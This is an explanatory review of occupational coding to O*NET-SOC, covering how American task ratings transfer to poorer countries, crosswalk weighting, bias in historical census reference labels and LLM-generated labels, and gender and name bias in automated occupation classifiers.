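Each O\*NET code comes with ratings, such as how important a skill is to the job. Researchers who code Kenyan jobs to O\*NET-SOC usually use those ratings too, and so assume that a Kenyan accountant does much the same work as an American one.

The assumption is reasonable for some jobs. Taylor, Li and colleagues (2008), in *The Transportability of Job Information Across Countries*, gave three O\*NET questionnaires, on work activities, skills and work styles, to 1,007 first-line supervisors, office clerks and computer programmers in 369 organisations in New Zealand, China and Hong Kong. Their average ratings differed from those of 370 Americans in similar jobs by small to moderate amounts, and both groups put the activities and skills in a similar order of importance. Few of the differences that the researchers had predicted from theories of national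 culture appeared. They concluded that for most purposes job information is likely to "transport quite well across countries".

That conclusion is broader than the evidence for it. Offices in many countries run in similar ways, and none of the three jobs was in farming, street trade or care. The setting can matter even within one country's public service. Shin, Morgeson and Campion (2006) studied American professionals in comparable jobs in 156 countries and found that the job requirements depended on the cultural context.

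The most useful test for poorer countries comes from Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation*. They used surveys from 47 countries that asked workers what they did on the job, for example whether they read professional journals, supervised others or could change the order of their tasks. They first searched the American data for the questions and cut-offs that best reproduced the O\*NET ratings. Across American occupations, the resulting measures correlated with O\*NET's at 0.77 for analytical work, 0.72 for interpersonal work and 0.55 for routine mental work. The researchers then applied the same questions everywhere and combined the answers into one number, the routine task intensity of a person's job:

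RTI = ln(*R*) − ln((*A* + *P*) / 2)

Here *R* is routine mental work, *A* is analytical work and *P* is interpersonal work. A higher RTI means a more routine job.

The team ranked occupations in each country from most to least routine, once using workers' survey answers and once using O\*NET. The two rankings correlated at 0.7 to 0.8 in the richest countries and at 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest. Even where O\*NET should fit well, its ratings and the surveys correlate at only about 0.75, so that is a fairer benchmark for the poorest countries than 1, and the drop from it is still large. To test whether the survey method caused the drop, the researchers applied the American survey averages to every country. The results were close to O\*NET's and unlike those from each country's own answers, so the difference comes from the work itself.

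O\*NET rates street sellers' work as highly interpersonal and very low in routine. When Lewandowski and colleagues applied those ratings to Bolivia, Ghana, Indonesia and Mexico, where many people sell in the street, clerks, sales workers and service workers as a group seemed to do less routine work than managers, professionals and technicians, but the workers' own answers showed the opposite. Researchers who relied on the American ratings to study automation could conclude that street sellers do highly varied work and overlook them.

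Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method and data from 42 countries. They found that analytical and interpersonal work increased three times as steeply with national income when they used local measures as when they used O\*NET. The gap between rich and poor countries was widest for managers, professionals and technicians. O\*NET therefore overstates how much analytical work people with these titles do in poorer countries.

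Caunedo and colleagues ranked occupations on each type of task and found that the rankings in low-income and high-income countries correlated above 0.95. This seems to favour O\*NET, but the comparison used about nine very broad groups, and professionals would be expected to do more analytical work than labourers in both Ghana and Norway. Lewandowski and colleagues ranked much narrower groups. The way the task scores were estimated probably raised the correlation too. Many people in the poorer countries had skipped questions (in Ghana, 63% gave no answer about reading), so Caunedo and colleagues estimated most task scores there from how much each occupation used computers, with a formula fitted mainly to richer countries. That makes the rankings in poor countries likely to resemble those in rich ones.

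The favourable and unfavourable results are therefore compatible. American ratings rank broad groups fairly well almost anywhere, and narrower occupations fairly well in rich countries. Caunedo and colleagues also cite Handel's earlier finding that local ratings were close to O\*NET's in many European countries. In lower-income countries, American ratings are a poor guide to how much of a task people do and to the ranking of narrower occupations. Both teams left out farmers, and their surveys in the poorest countries covered only towns and cities, so there is least evidence on the workers whom the American list probably fits worst.

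Ratings that are wrong for individual countries can also distort global estimates. In a 2020 study of 87 countries, Lewandowski and colleagues calculated that the share of workers in non-routine jobs rose by 9 percentage points between the early 2000s and the mid-2010s with O\*NET ratings, but by 5 with country-specific ones. With O\*NET ratings, low- and middle-income countries had become the main suppliers of non-routine work by 2017, whereas with country-specific ratings, more than half of non-routine workers were still in high-income countries, which had 24% of all the workers studied. India, Brazil and Nigeria had no suitable survey, so the researchers predicted their ratings from income, internet use and schooling. The trend is also in dispute, because Caunedo and colleagues found that routine work had declined at a similar pace in rich and poor countries since 2006. Both teams agree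 that the same occupation usually involves less analytical and interpersonal work in a poorer country.

### When one code becomes two

Researchers often start with jobs that a national statistics office has already coded, then use a crosswalk to convert those codes to the SOC. If a local code matches two American ones, someone has to decide how to divide the workers between them.

Take an invented country whose official list has a single code for nurses. The SOC has one code for registered nurses and another for licensed practical nurses, who train for less time. Suppose that registered nurses score 70 on an O\*NET skill measure and practical nurses score 50. If the crosswalk assigns a share *w* of the country's nurses to the first code, their average score is 70*w* + 50(1 − *w*). For 10,000 nurses, three common ways of choosing *w* give these results (all the numbers are made up):

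| Weights | Registered nurses | Practical nurses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 60 |
| US employment | 8,000 | 2,000 | 66 |
| Local survey | 3,000 | 7,000 | 56 |

Suppose that the country's electricians, nearly all of them men, match a single SOC code with a score of 62. Nursing, a mostly female job, then looks more skilled than electrical work with American weights but less skilled with equal or local weights, although the nurses and their work are the same in every row. A crosswalk that sent every nurse to the most common American match would give nurses an average score of 70.

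Local weights are the right choice for the national average, as long as the two scores suit the country, but they can hide differences within it. Suppose 4,000 of the nurses work in cities and 6,000 in the countryside, and that 2,700 of the urban nurses but only 300 of the rural ones have jobs like a registered nurse's. The true averages are then 63.5 in the cities and 51 in the countryside. The crosswalk assigns every nurse the same score, 56, so the gap disappears. Gaps between castes, ethnic groups, or women and men would disappear in the same way if the groups were unevenly spread across the two kinds of nursing.

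A small sample can be enough to estimate local weights. An expert could read the job descriptions of 300 randomly chosen nurses and code each one directly to the SOC. If 30% were registered nurses, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, which would put the average score between 55 and 57. That is precise enough to settle the comparison with electricians. To estimate the gap between city and countryside, the expert would need a large enough sample from each.

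Even crosswalks between editions of the same American list involve judgement. In *Enabling Workforce Intelligence through Occupational Taxonomy Alignment*, Xu, Loaiza and Uribe criticise manual crosswalks for matching titles and categories while showing little about how job content differs, and for handling many-to-many matches badly. Their program compares occupations by the text of their tasks and by which tasks tend to occur together. They used it to match 959 O\*NET occupations from 2017 to the 894 in the 2024 data. The program's first choice agreed with the official crosswalk for 776 of the 959 (81%), and the official match was among its first five choices for another 118. The test can't show whether the remaining disagreements are errors in the program or in the crosswalk. Xu and colleagues propose applying the method across countries, which would require task descriptions written for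 local jobs, because American descriptions would miss the differences that make a crosswalk between countries hard.

### O\*NET in worldwide measures of AI use

AI companies now apply O\*NET to far more countries than its designers intended. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts people's conversations with its Claude models by kind of work. In the newest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) matches each conversation to a task and the task to the occupation whose workers typically do it. A related measure of how exposed jobs are to AI also takes its tasks from O\*NET, which, according to Anthropic, lists them for around 800 occupations in the United States.

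The June edition reports that conversations matched to better-paid occupations use more tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The conversations come from around the world, but the wages are American. A request from a user in India for help with an advertising campaign may be matched to marketing managers, whose American wage is $80 an hour. The pattern may well hold elsewhere, since managers earn more than clerks in most countries, but the size of the effect is less certain because pay gaps between occupations vary by country.

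Anthropic says it cannot conclusively identify the jobs of the people making requests. Managers were 23% of the respondents to its survey of about 9,700 users, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for other things, such as writing or analysis, so counting conversations by occupation measures tasks rather than workers. Anthropic also cautions that its respondents do not represent the general population, that not everyone in an occupation does all its tasks, and that classifying Claude's work accurately "will remain a moving target". The main text doesn't discuss whether American task lists suit users in other countries.

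In the survey, respondents in high-income countries put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than respondents elsewhere did. Measures calculated from occupations usually show more exposure to AI in richer countries. Anthropic suggests that AI may be able to replace more of the day-to-day work of people in lower-income countries, which fits the evidence that the same occupation involves more routine work there. But Claude's users in poorer countries may also be an unusual group. In an edition from September 2025, Anthropic put India's use at 0.27 times the level expected from its population. More than half of that use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, and programmers may find that AI can do more of their work.

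Another option is to classify activities without assigning an occupation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work-related use in nearly 100 countries into 165 "intermediate work activities", a level of O\*NET that groups similar tasks from different occupations. "Developing marketing content" describes what a shopkeeper in Nairobi does with ChatGPT without putting the shopkeeper in the American category of marketing manager. But these activities are vague. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, warn that measures built from chat logs put too many chats into generic activities that many occupations share. They instead surveyed American workers about their occupations and tasks. A similar survey in other countries would show who uses AI for what, as long as its list of tasks included those that local workers do.

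### Which list to use first

ISCO-08 is the natural choice for comparing countries because many national lists follow it and it covers informal work better than the SOC. The worker surveys behind the 47-country study also use it, so researchers can attach local measures of routine work without converting to American codes first. But its categories are coarser than the SOC's, and Lewandowski, Park and Schotte found uneven coding in farming.

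A national list usually fits local job titles, training and law better than the SOC does. India's National Classification of Occupations, for example, keeps the structure of ISCO-08 and adds more specific occupations beneath it. A national list can still divide men's work more finely than women's, so it needs the same checks as the SOC. Job titles in other languages also bring difficulties that English titles mostly lack, such as gendered endings in German.

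For most projects outside the United States, the safest order is to code to the local list first, keep the original job description, and convert to the American codes later. Coders can easily merge two local codes into one American code, but they need more information to split one American code into the local jobs it combines. If the local list is the coarser one, as in the nursing example, the coder should go back to the description and code it to the SOC directly. Coding everything twice was rarely practical for clerks, but a program can do it with little extra effort. The second set of codes will also contain errors, so a local expert should check a sample, with extra cases from informal work and from any group the project intends to compare.

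Coding directly to O\*NET-SOC is defensible for formal jobs in high-income countries, especially if the project needs only a rough ranking of occupations. It is much harder to justify for measuring skill levels in a poorer country. In such a country, American employment figures are an equally doubtful benchmark for judging whether a coder is biased.

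## Checking who and what produced the reference labels

An automated coder learns from codes that a person or a program assigned earlier, and developers usually score it against more codes from the same source. If those reference labels are biased, an automated coder that copies the bias will look accurate. Suppose 100 women manage restaurants, but the people who labelled their records coded 80 as managers and 20 as waitresses. An automated coder that repeats those labels scores 100%, so a developer who saw only the scores would choose it over one that correctly codes all 100 women as managers and scores 80%.

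To spot this, a developer has to find out who made the labels and what rules they followed. The US census is the clearest example because many of its rules survive.

### Census clerks and "unusual" occupations

For the 1900 census, clerks copied each person's answers from the census form onto a punch card. According to the history on ABC-CLIO's website, occupation codes 0 and 1 marked jobs that either sex could do, 2 to 7 were for men, and 8 and 9 were for women. Staff went back to the form whenever a card looked unusual, such as those of people over 90, women with more than ten children, Black people living in the North, and anyone in an unexpected occupation for their sex.

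The historian Margo Conk, whose article *Accuracy, Efficiency, and Bias* (1981) covers the census's treatment of women's work from 1890 to 1940, thought this system would bias the clerks. In a passage that ABC-CLIO quotes, she argues that clerks knew their work would be rejected if they put a woman in a "male" occupation or a man in a "female" one, even if the form supported it, and that they could avoid this by choosing an uncontroversial code. She adds that the checks never flagged an adult white man born in the country as "unusual" for holding a high-status job.

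We can't infer from an incentive how many codes the clerks changed, and many unexpected entries survived. In a 1907 volume on the same census, the Census Bureau reported women in all but nine of the listed occupations, including 508 machinists, 185 blacksmiths, and 45 railway engineers and firemen. Recoding the original answers would be one way to estimate how many other entries the clerks changed. IPUMS, which publishes historical census records, has done this for samples from before 1940, using the Bureau's 1950 categories. Rare jobs require a large sample, because a 1% sample of the population would probably include at most one of those 45 railway women. Recoding also can't recover an occupation that the census taker wrote down wrongly.

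The Bureau's own reason for the checks was that many odd entries were mistakes. In a 1929 census monograph, Joseph Hill wrote that the few women listed as carpenters, blacksmiths or locomotive engineers were sporadic cases, and that many were probably errors on the form or in the counting. Hill also suspected that broad categories misled readers. The census counted 2,198 women as labourers in blast furnaces and steel mills. Hill thought many of them probably scrubbed or swept, but admitted that the figures couldn't show what they did.

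Lopresti, a librarian whose book ABC-CLIO excerpts, describes how census staff checked women's occupations in 1920. When they found a woman in an unexpected occupation, they looked for a mistake and corrected any they found. Otherwise they let the entry stand, though they were almost certain it was wrong. They didn't check men in the same jobs. For the 1930 census, the Bureau removed carpenters, porters and sheriffs, among others, from its list of peculiar occupations for women. If the number of women carpenters rose after that, part of the rise could have come from the end of the checks.

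*1940 Occupation, Industry, and Class of Worker Coding and Verification* (Jenkens, 1983) reproduces the 1940 list, which had more than 70 entries, including butchers, electricians, plumbers and locomotive engineers. If a woman was recorded in a listed job, staff checked her form for an error in her occupation or sex. For children under 18, clerks changed many codes without checking for an error, for example from carpenter to carpenter's apprentice and from nurse to child's nurse. Clerks also used sex to fill in blanks. If a farm labourer living with family on a farm had not stated the type of employment, they coded a woman as an unpaid family worker and an adult man as a wage earner, unless something on the form suggested otherwise. A program trained on those records would learn that women on farms work unpaid, partly from codes that clerks had assigned using this rule.

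According to ABC-CLIO, the 1940 census recorded about 1,500 women working for the railways as engineers, firemen, mechanics, repairmen and car shop workers, but the published reports counted all of them as "tailors and tailoresses". This is the least well documented of the 1940 changes, because ABC-CLIO cites no census document for it and Jenkens's description of the coding rules doesn't mention it. Those rules would have flagged the engineers, firemen and mechanics, but they required checking each form for errors, not moving everyone to the same unrelated occupation. If the account is right, someone probably made one decision about the whole group at a later stage.

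### How a reasonable suspicion removes real workers

Staff who doubted an entry because of the worker's sex were relying on a prior, a belief about how likely something is before looking at the evidence in the particular case. Bayes' theorem gives the correct way to combine the two. Let *p* be the share of women who really do a job, and let *e* be the chance that a woman in another job gets its code by mistake. If clerks correctly record every woman who does the job, the probability that an entry is true is:

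P(true | entry) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

In a hypothetical census of 1 million working women and 1 million working men, 100 women and 10,000 men drive locomotives, and 2 in every 10,000 other workers get the locomotive driver code by mistake. That adds about 200 false entries for women, so only 100 of their 300 entries, or one in three, are correct. The same error rate adds 198 false entries to the men's 10,000 correct ones, so 98% of the men's entries are correct and staff would be right to trust them more.

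What matters is what they then do with the women's. In the last row of this table, staff ask the employer about each woman, and the answer supports 95% of the true entries and 5% of the false ones:

| Treatment of the 300 entries | Real drivers kept | Errors kept | Published number of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Reject all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the employer | 95 | 10 | 105 |

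Accepting everything leaves 200 women with the wrong code, while rejecting everything leaves 100. Rejecting everything is therefore the more accurate of the two rules overall, but it leaves no female locomotive drivers in the data. A program trained on that data would learn never to assign this job to a woman, and a test against labels from the same census would count that as correct.

Asking the employer gets close to the true number because it brings in new evidence. A clerk who rereads the same form, already convinced that women don't drive trains, adds very little. If staff check only women in unexpected jobs, even a good check leaves the men's 198 errors in place. It also misses any woman driver whom the census taker recorded as a housewife, because that entry doesn't look odd.

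### What human coders see, and how often they agree

Census clerks continued to see personal details long after 1940. *Who had an occupation?* (Meyer, 2009) describes a visit to the Census Bureau's processing centre in Indiana, where coders could see each person's sex, age, years of education, city and state along with the answers about work. Alba Edwards, who also graded occupations by skill, had similarly told clerks in 1910 to always consider a person's sex, age, place in the household and home ownership when classifying an answer.

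Some of these details can help. Meyer notes that people often describe their jobs too briefly or make them sound grander than they are, and years of education could help a coder decide whether an "engineer" designs machines or runs a boiler. Showing coders a person's sex is harder to justify, because it only indicates what men and women typically do. Meyer doesn't report whether seeing it changed any codes. An agency could test this by hiding sex from a random half of its coders and comparing the codes the two halves give to women.

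Labels can have different origins, even within one survey. In a large sample from 1997–98, coders passed 17% of cases to specialists, who could look up the employer and consult reference books. The answers may also come from a relative or neighbour, who might know a job title but not the duties. A developer who receives only the final codes can't tell which ones came from a specialist or were based on secondhand answers.

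Agreement between coders gives a rough estimate of how often each one is right. Suppose that two coders are each right with probability *a*, make their mistakes independently, and never choose the same wrong code. They then agree with probability *a*², so the 44% to 89% agreement that Langezaal and colleagues report would mean that each coder is right about 66% to 94% of the time. A program that always chose the right code would match a single coder's labels no more often than that.

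High agreement between coders doesn't rule out bias, because they may share the same assumptions. Two coders who both assume that a woman in an accounts office is a clerk will agree with each other and may both be wrong. Disagreements can be more useful for finding bias. If coders often disagree over whether a job is bookkeeper or accounting clerk, a developer can check whether the final label is clerk more often for women than for men with similar job descriptions.

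Conk's point about incentives applies here. In 1940, supervisors decided how much to check each clerk's work based on the clerk's earlier error rate. This used checkers' time sensibly, but it rewarded clerks for predicting the checker's choice. A crowdsourcing project that pays people for agreeing with the majority would have the same problem.

### Labels from vendors and language models

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* points out that the occupation codes in a commercial dataset are often produced by another program, and that their accuracy is often unknown. The researchers found that Lightcast's codes for its American résumés were only 63% accurate, and replaced them with codes from their own language-model coder, which did better in a crowdsourced evaluation. They were comparing career progress by gender and race, and a wrong code can make an ordinary job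 change look like a promotion or a demotion. If Lightcast's mistakes were more common for one group, they could have created or hidden a gap between groups.

To test the three-stage O\*NET-SOC coder, Achananuparp and colleagues had GPT-4o choose each reference label from the competing systems' codes. They shuffled the codes and allowed GPT-4o to answer that none fitted. They repeated this three times and took the majority choice, breaking ties at random. One person who knew the taxonomy fairly well then labelled 100 records independently. The paper reports an 82% "correlation" with GPT-4o, which presumably means that the two chose the same code for 82 records.

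That is a small check for a taxonomy with 1,016 occupations, since 100 records can cover at most 100 of them. The 82% agreement rate has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. Differences between groups would be even harder to detect. If 50 of the records had belonged to women and 50 to men, the gap between their agreement rates would have had to be about 15 points to be statistically significant.

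Choosing labels from the systems' own answers also causes a problem that more records wouldn't solve. If every system makes the same mistake, the correct code isn't among the options. Asking the same model three times reduces random variation but not a consistent bias towards one kind of answer. A system can therefore score higher by favouring the same codes for a job title as GPT-4o, whether or not they are correct.

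The results are somewhat reassuring. The five language models' scores did not differ significantly, so GPT-4o did not clearly favour GPT-3.5 Turbo, another OpenAI model. GPT-4o also judged 63.4% of Lightcast's codes to be correct, very close to the figure in the career study. But two methods can reach the same total while disagreeing about individual records, and neither total gives the error rate for women or for any ethnic group. Achananuparp and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator is "not entirely free from bias" and recommend checking it against more human labels.

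The records also didn't include duties, so a judge could at best name the usual occupation for each title. A high score therefore doesn't show how often the coder is right about people whose work differs from what their title suggests. A newer model than GPT-4o might choose better from the same list, but it would have no more information about the work.

A safer procedure would start with two people labelling a sample without seeing any program's answers. The sample should include enough records from each group the developer wants to compare. If a language model matches the human labels equally well for every group, the developer has some grounds for letting it label the rest.

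### Who is missing from the labels

Achananuparp and colleagues excluded job titles that had more than seven words or contained characters that were not alphanumeric or not in ASCII, a basic character set without accented letters. Short, plain titles are easier to process, but the rule excludes "diseñadora", Spanish for "designer". Read strictly, it also excludes "server/bartender", a format people with two roles often use. These filters may exclude Spanish speakers and people in small businesses more than others. The researchers did not measure the effect on any group, so it could be negligible.

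The source of the records probably matters more. The résumés came from American users of sites such as LinkedIn and Stack Overflow, and few cleaners, farm workers or home care aides need a profile there. The career study, which uses the same company's data, notes that people with degrees are well represented compared with those who have less education. Its own sample went from about 10 million profiles to 228,710 careers, partly because of these filters:

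| What the researchers removed | Who may be missing as a result |
|---|---|
| Profiles without a bachelor's degree | Most people in manual and care work |
| Titles such as "owner", or with several roles in one | The self-employed, and people who do several jobs in a small firm |
| People with a long gap between graduation and their first job | People who first raised children, cared for relatives or were ill |
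| Jobs that overlapped with one already on the list | People with two jobs at once |

The limit on the gap was 3.75 years for people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, and longer for those with higher degrees. A long gap could mean that the profile left out the person's real first job, so the researchers set each limit to exclude about a quarter of the gaps. Women more often leave paid work to look after children, so this filter may well have removed more women than men, though the size of any difference is unknown. These choices are reasonable for a study of graduates' early careers, but would be much less so for a training set meant for use on the whole workforce.

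Older labels leave out people whose work officials did not count as an occupation. Lopresti gives the example of a factory worker who earned six dollars a week while his wife earned seven by taking in boarders. The census counted both as having an occupation. If his pay rose to eight dollars while her work and earnings stayed the same, the census no longer counted her as having one, because keeping a boarding house counted only when it was the household's main source of income.

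In *Beyond “undercounting”*, Mol (2025) argues that censuses can be used to study women's work, although some historians consider them too unreliable. Ideas about gender shaped what the Swedish censuses from 1910 to 1940 recorded, but Mol finds that census staff dealt with women's work in more sophisticated ways than historians had recognised. Researchers can still learn a great deal from such records if they know how officials made them. The same approach suits training labels, but only if somebody wrote down the rules for assigning them.

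### What a label record should state

A developer should publish a short note with every set of reference labels, beginning with who or what did the coding. This includes the number, training and working conditions of any human coders and the name and version of any software. It also helps to state how the records were divided among them. The caption to the National Archives photograph *Population and Housing Editors, Negro Section, ca, 1940* describes white and Black census employees doing similar work in separate office areas. There is no evidence that this affected the codes, but when separate teams code different parts of a population, a difference in the teams' habits can look like a difference between the people whose records they coded.

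The record should then list everything the coders saw, such as duties, names, sex, education, and any codes that a program had suggested. It should also include their instructions, especially the rules for filling in blanks and sending answers back. Later census takers had a better rule for odd job titles than the 1940 clerks had for women in unexpected jobs. An instruction reproduced by IPUMS told them to accept a strange-sounding title, such as "sand hog" for a tunnel worker, if the respondent was sure it was correct.

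The developer should keep each coder's first answer as well as the final code, and name whoever made the decision, so that others can see how disputes were settled. Changes made by rule should be flagged separately. In its records for 1860 to 1900, IPUMS recodes any woman listed as a "housekeeper" from an occupation to "keeping house" if she was related to the head of the household. The rule is defensible because census instructions from 1880 and 1900 reserved the title for paid staff, though it would misclassify a woman whose uncle paid her to run his house. IPUMS flags every record that the rule affects, so researchers can reverse the change. By contrast, the published 1880 census counted 6,618 women in clerical jobs without enough detail to separate the clerks from the bookkeepers, cashiers and accountants. Officials assigned about 60% of them to the clerks, and readers had no way to reverse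 this.

The record should give the number of people each filter removed, by group where the data allow it. If the groups are unknown, the developer can code a few hundred of the rejected records by hand to at least show which occupations the filters removed most often.

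## Testing whether a person's gender, race or class changes the predicted occupation

Besides describing a person's work, a biography or résumé usually contains a name, pronouns and other clues to the person's gender, race or class. An automated coder can use those clues even when its categories and reference labels are sound. Researchers test for this by comparing error rates for women and men in the same occupation, or by changing only a marker such as a name and checking whether the predicted occupation changes. Two inputs that differ only in such a marker form a counterfactual pair.

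Both methods test classification, where a text describes a real person and there is a correct answer. Other studies use a language model to invent a worker or to judge job applicants. A model can favour men in one of these tasks and women in another.

### The *Bias in Bios* experiment

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) established the method that most later studies follow. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name, then "is a" and a job title from the SOC, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They took the reference label from that sentence and used the rest of the biography as the input. The labels therefore did not depend on a clerk's or program's assessment of whether a woman was likely to do the job.

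The researchers kept the 28 most common occupations after merging a few titles, combining economics professors and other kinds of professor into one class. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which left out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. The dataset has 397,340 biographies, and its classes range in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. It tests 28 job titles rather than the SOC's 867 codes, and it provides little evidence about cleaners or farm workers, who seldom have a biography online.

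De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 65% of the biographies and tested them on another 25%, or 99,335 people. The simplest used a bag of words, which records the words in a text and ignores their order. Another averaged the embeddings of the words. The most complex was a neural network that processed the words in sequence, forwards and backwards, and learned how much weight to give each one. They trained every classifier twice, once on the full text and once on text they had "scrubbed" by deleting first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr".

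To measure bias, they used the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places there. The TPR gap is the difference between two groups:

Gap = TPR(women) − TPR(men)

For surgeons, the bag-of-words classifier with names and pronouns had a TPR of 54.5% for women and 71% for men, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Across occupations, the classifier tended to miss a larger share of whichever gender was in the minority. The table gives the correlation between the gap and the share of women across the 28 occupations, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles for those of the other gender.

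| Classifier | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

Scrubbing made the gaps smaller and left overall accuracy roughly the same. The correlations fell much less, because a correlation measures how regular a pattern is, not how large the gaps are. Some occupations still had very large gaps after scrubbing.

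### Why a minority's share shrinks

A lower TPR for a group also reduces its share of the people whom the classifier gets right. Let *π* be the true share of women in an occupation, and let *T*w and *T*m be the true positive rates for women and men. Out of *N* people, the classifier correctly places *πNT*w women and (1 − *π*)*NT*m men. The ratio of women to men among the correct predictions is:

*πT*w / ((1 − *π*)*T*m) = (*π* / (1 − *π*)) × (*T*w / *T*m)

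The first factor on the right is the true ratio of women to men. If women have the lower TPR, the second factor is below 1, so the ratio and women's share both fall. This is true for a group of any size, but if the group is already the minority, the occupation looks more unequal than it is. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding the imbalance.

Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Out of 10,000 surgeons with the same gender mix, the classifier would correctly identify 796 of the 1,460 women (54.5%) and 6,063 of the 8,540 men (71%). Women would then be 11.6% of the correctly identified surgeons.

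The calculation leaves out people the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons. A recruiter searching for surgeons would see them too, so the share of women in the results could be higher or lower than 11.6%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated keeping only the correctly classified people in the pool for the next round. The minority shrank every time. With the surgeon rates held fixed, women's share would drop from 14.6% to about 4% after five rounds. The simulation assumes that people leave an occupation when a program misclassifies them, but a surgeon whom a website lists as a "physician" is still a surgeon. This feedback loop is more plausible in recruitment, where people hired this year become the experienced candidates of later years.

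### Why gender is useful to a classifier

A classifier trained to make as few mistakes as possible has a statistical reason to use gender. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) gives the counts for two similar jobs in the *Bias in Bios* training data:

| | Paralegals | Attorneys | Paralegals per 100 attorneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 973 | 8,105 | 12 |
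| Men | 173 | 13,064 | 1.3 |

Suppose a biography's wording is ten times as likely for a paralegal as for an attorney. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the starting odds of being a paralegal by ten. For a woman the odds become 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55%, and for a man they become 0.13 to 1, or 12%. The best guess from the same words is therefore "paralegal" for her and "attorney" for him. Using gender this way makes fewer mistakes overall than ignoring it, but it mislabels many male paralegals as attorneys. The census clerks made the same kind of mistake when they doubted women in unexpected jobs.

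In the swap test, some men's biographies got the right occupation only after the researchers gave them women's pronouns. The bag-of-words classifier had originally labelled 7.1% of the paralegals in this group as attorneys, the largest figure for any pair of occupations among the men. In the equivalent group of women, it had labelled 14.7% of the rappers as models, 8.5% of the pastors as teachers and 3.8% of the surgeons as physicians. Misclassification can also place people in a higher-status job, as it did with the male paralegals.

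Language models also rely on gender when a sentence is ambiguous. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late, which could grammatically be either person. The researchers wrote 15 such sentences, varied the pronoun and the order of the two jobs, and gave each of the 60 versions to every model three times. On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". Their choices were closer to people's beliefs about who does these jobs than to employment statistics. Only 5% of their answers mentioned the ambiguity.

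Kotek and colleagues then added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", so that each sentence contained the answer. The models got 97% to 99% right, even though half the sentences went against the stereotype. So gender had the most influence when other information was missing. An occupation coder lacks such information more often when it gets a name and a vague job title than when it gets a full biography. All four models date from 2023, so the exact ratios are out of date.

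### Words that reveal gender after scrubbing

Biographies of women and men in the same occupation differ in more than names and pronouns, so scrubbing those words may not remove every gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested for such differences by training new classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. They used 21 occupations with equal numbers of women and men in each, so the occupation did not help predict gender and guessing would be right half the time. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%.

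To find the words responsible, the researchers added up the weight that the network gave each word when it predicted gender. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" had the highest totals in every run. The network that predicts occupations gave "women" more weight in all 28 occupations when it was trained on scrubbed text than when pronouns were available. The researchers conclude that the word had become a proxy for the missing markers.

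Deleting these words too would not solve the problem. So many words correlate with gender that removing them all would destroy the biographies, and some of them describe the work, such as "women" in a physician's biography, which may refer to the patients. Some of the remaining gap may come from real differences in specialism, since a classifier will miss more women if they more often do a less typical version of the job. Weight on a gendered word doesn't always cause a gap either, since the network gave "women" some weight even in occupations where it recognised both genders equally well.

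De-Arteaga and colleagues also gave unscrubbed biographies to a network trained on text from which the word "she" had been removed. This network gave "she" more weight than the network trained on full text did. The embeddings it started from already placed "she" near other words about women. A developer who scrubs the training data therefore has to scrub every new input too.

### What newer models do

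The gaps persist in newer models. It is harder to say whether they have shrunk, because recent studies use different samples, prompts and measures.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence. For each of the 28 occupations, they took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men, with names and pronouns removed, and inserted each of 470 first names into every biography. That made 3,553,200 prompts for each of four small open models. Because the biographies were the same for every name, differences in how women and men write about themselves could not affect the comparison.

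True positive rates (TPRs) tended to be higher for names that matched an occupation's usual gender. With Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between how female a name is and its TPR was 0.68 for dietitians (93% women in the dataset) and −0.55 for pastors (24% women). One dietitian's biography describes a nutrition coaching practice and mentions pregnancy and becoming a mother. The model answered "personal trainer" when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota and "dietitian" when it was Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie. The paper gives two such examples, which can't show how often this happens, and the correlations don't show how many people would get a different code.

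An and colleagues also measured how feminine each name was in the models' internal embeddings. This only partly predicted which occupations would show bias. It did not predict the bias for nurses and journalists, for example, so examining a model's internals cannot replace testing its output.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, tested two Llama models before trying to correct them. Llama-3.1 predicted the right occupation for 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men, and Llama-3.2 for 74.8% and 68.7%. These figures don't establish that the 2019 result has reversed, because that result was about gaps within occupations, while overall accuracy also depends on which jobs people have. It will be higher for women if more of them work in occupations that are easy to recognise.

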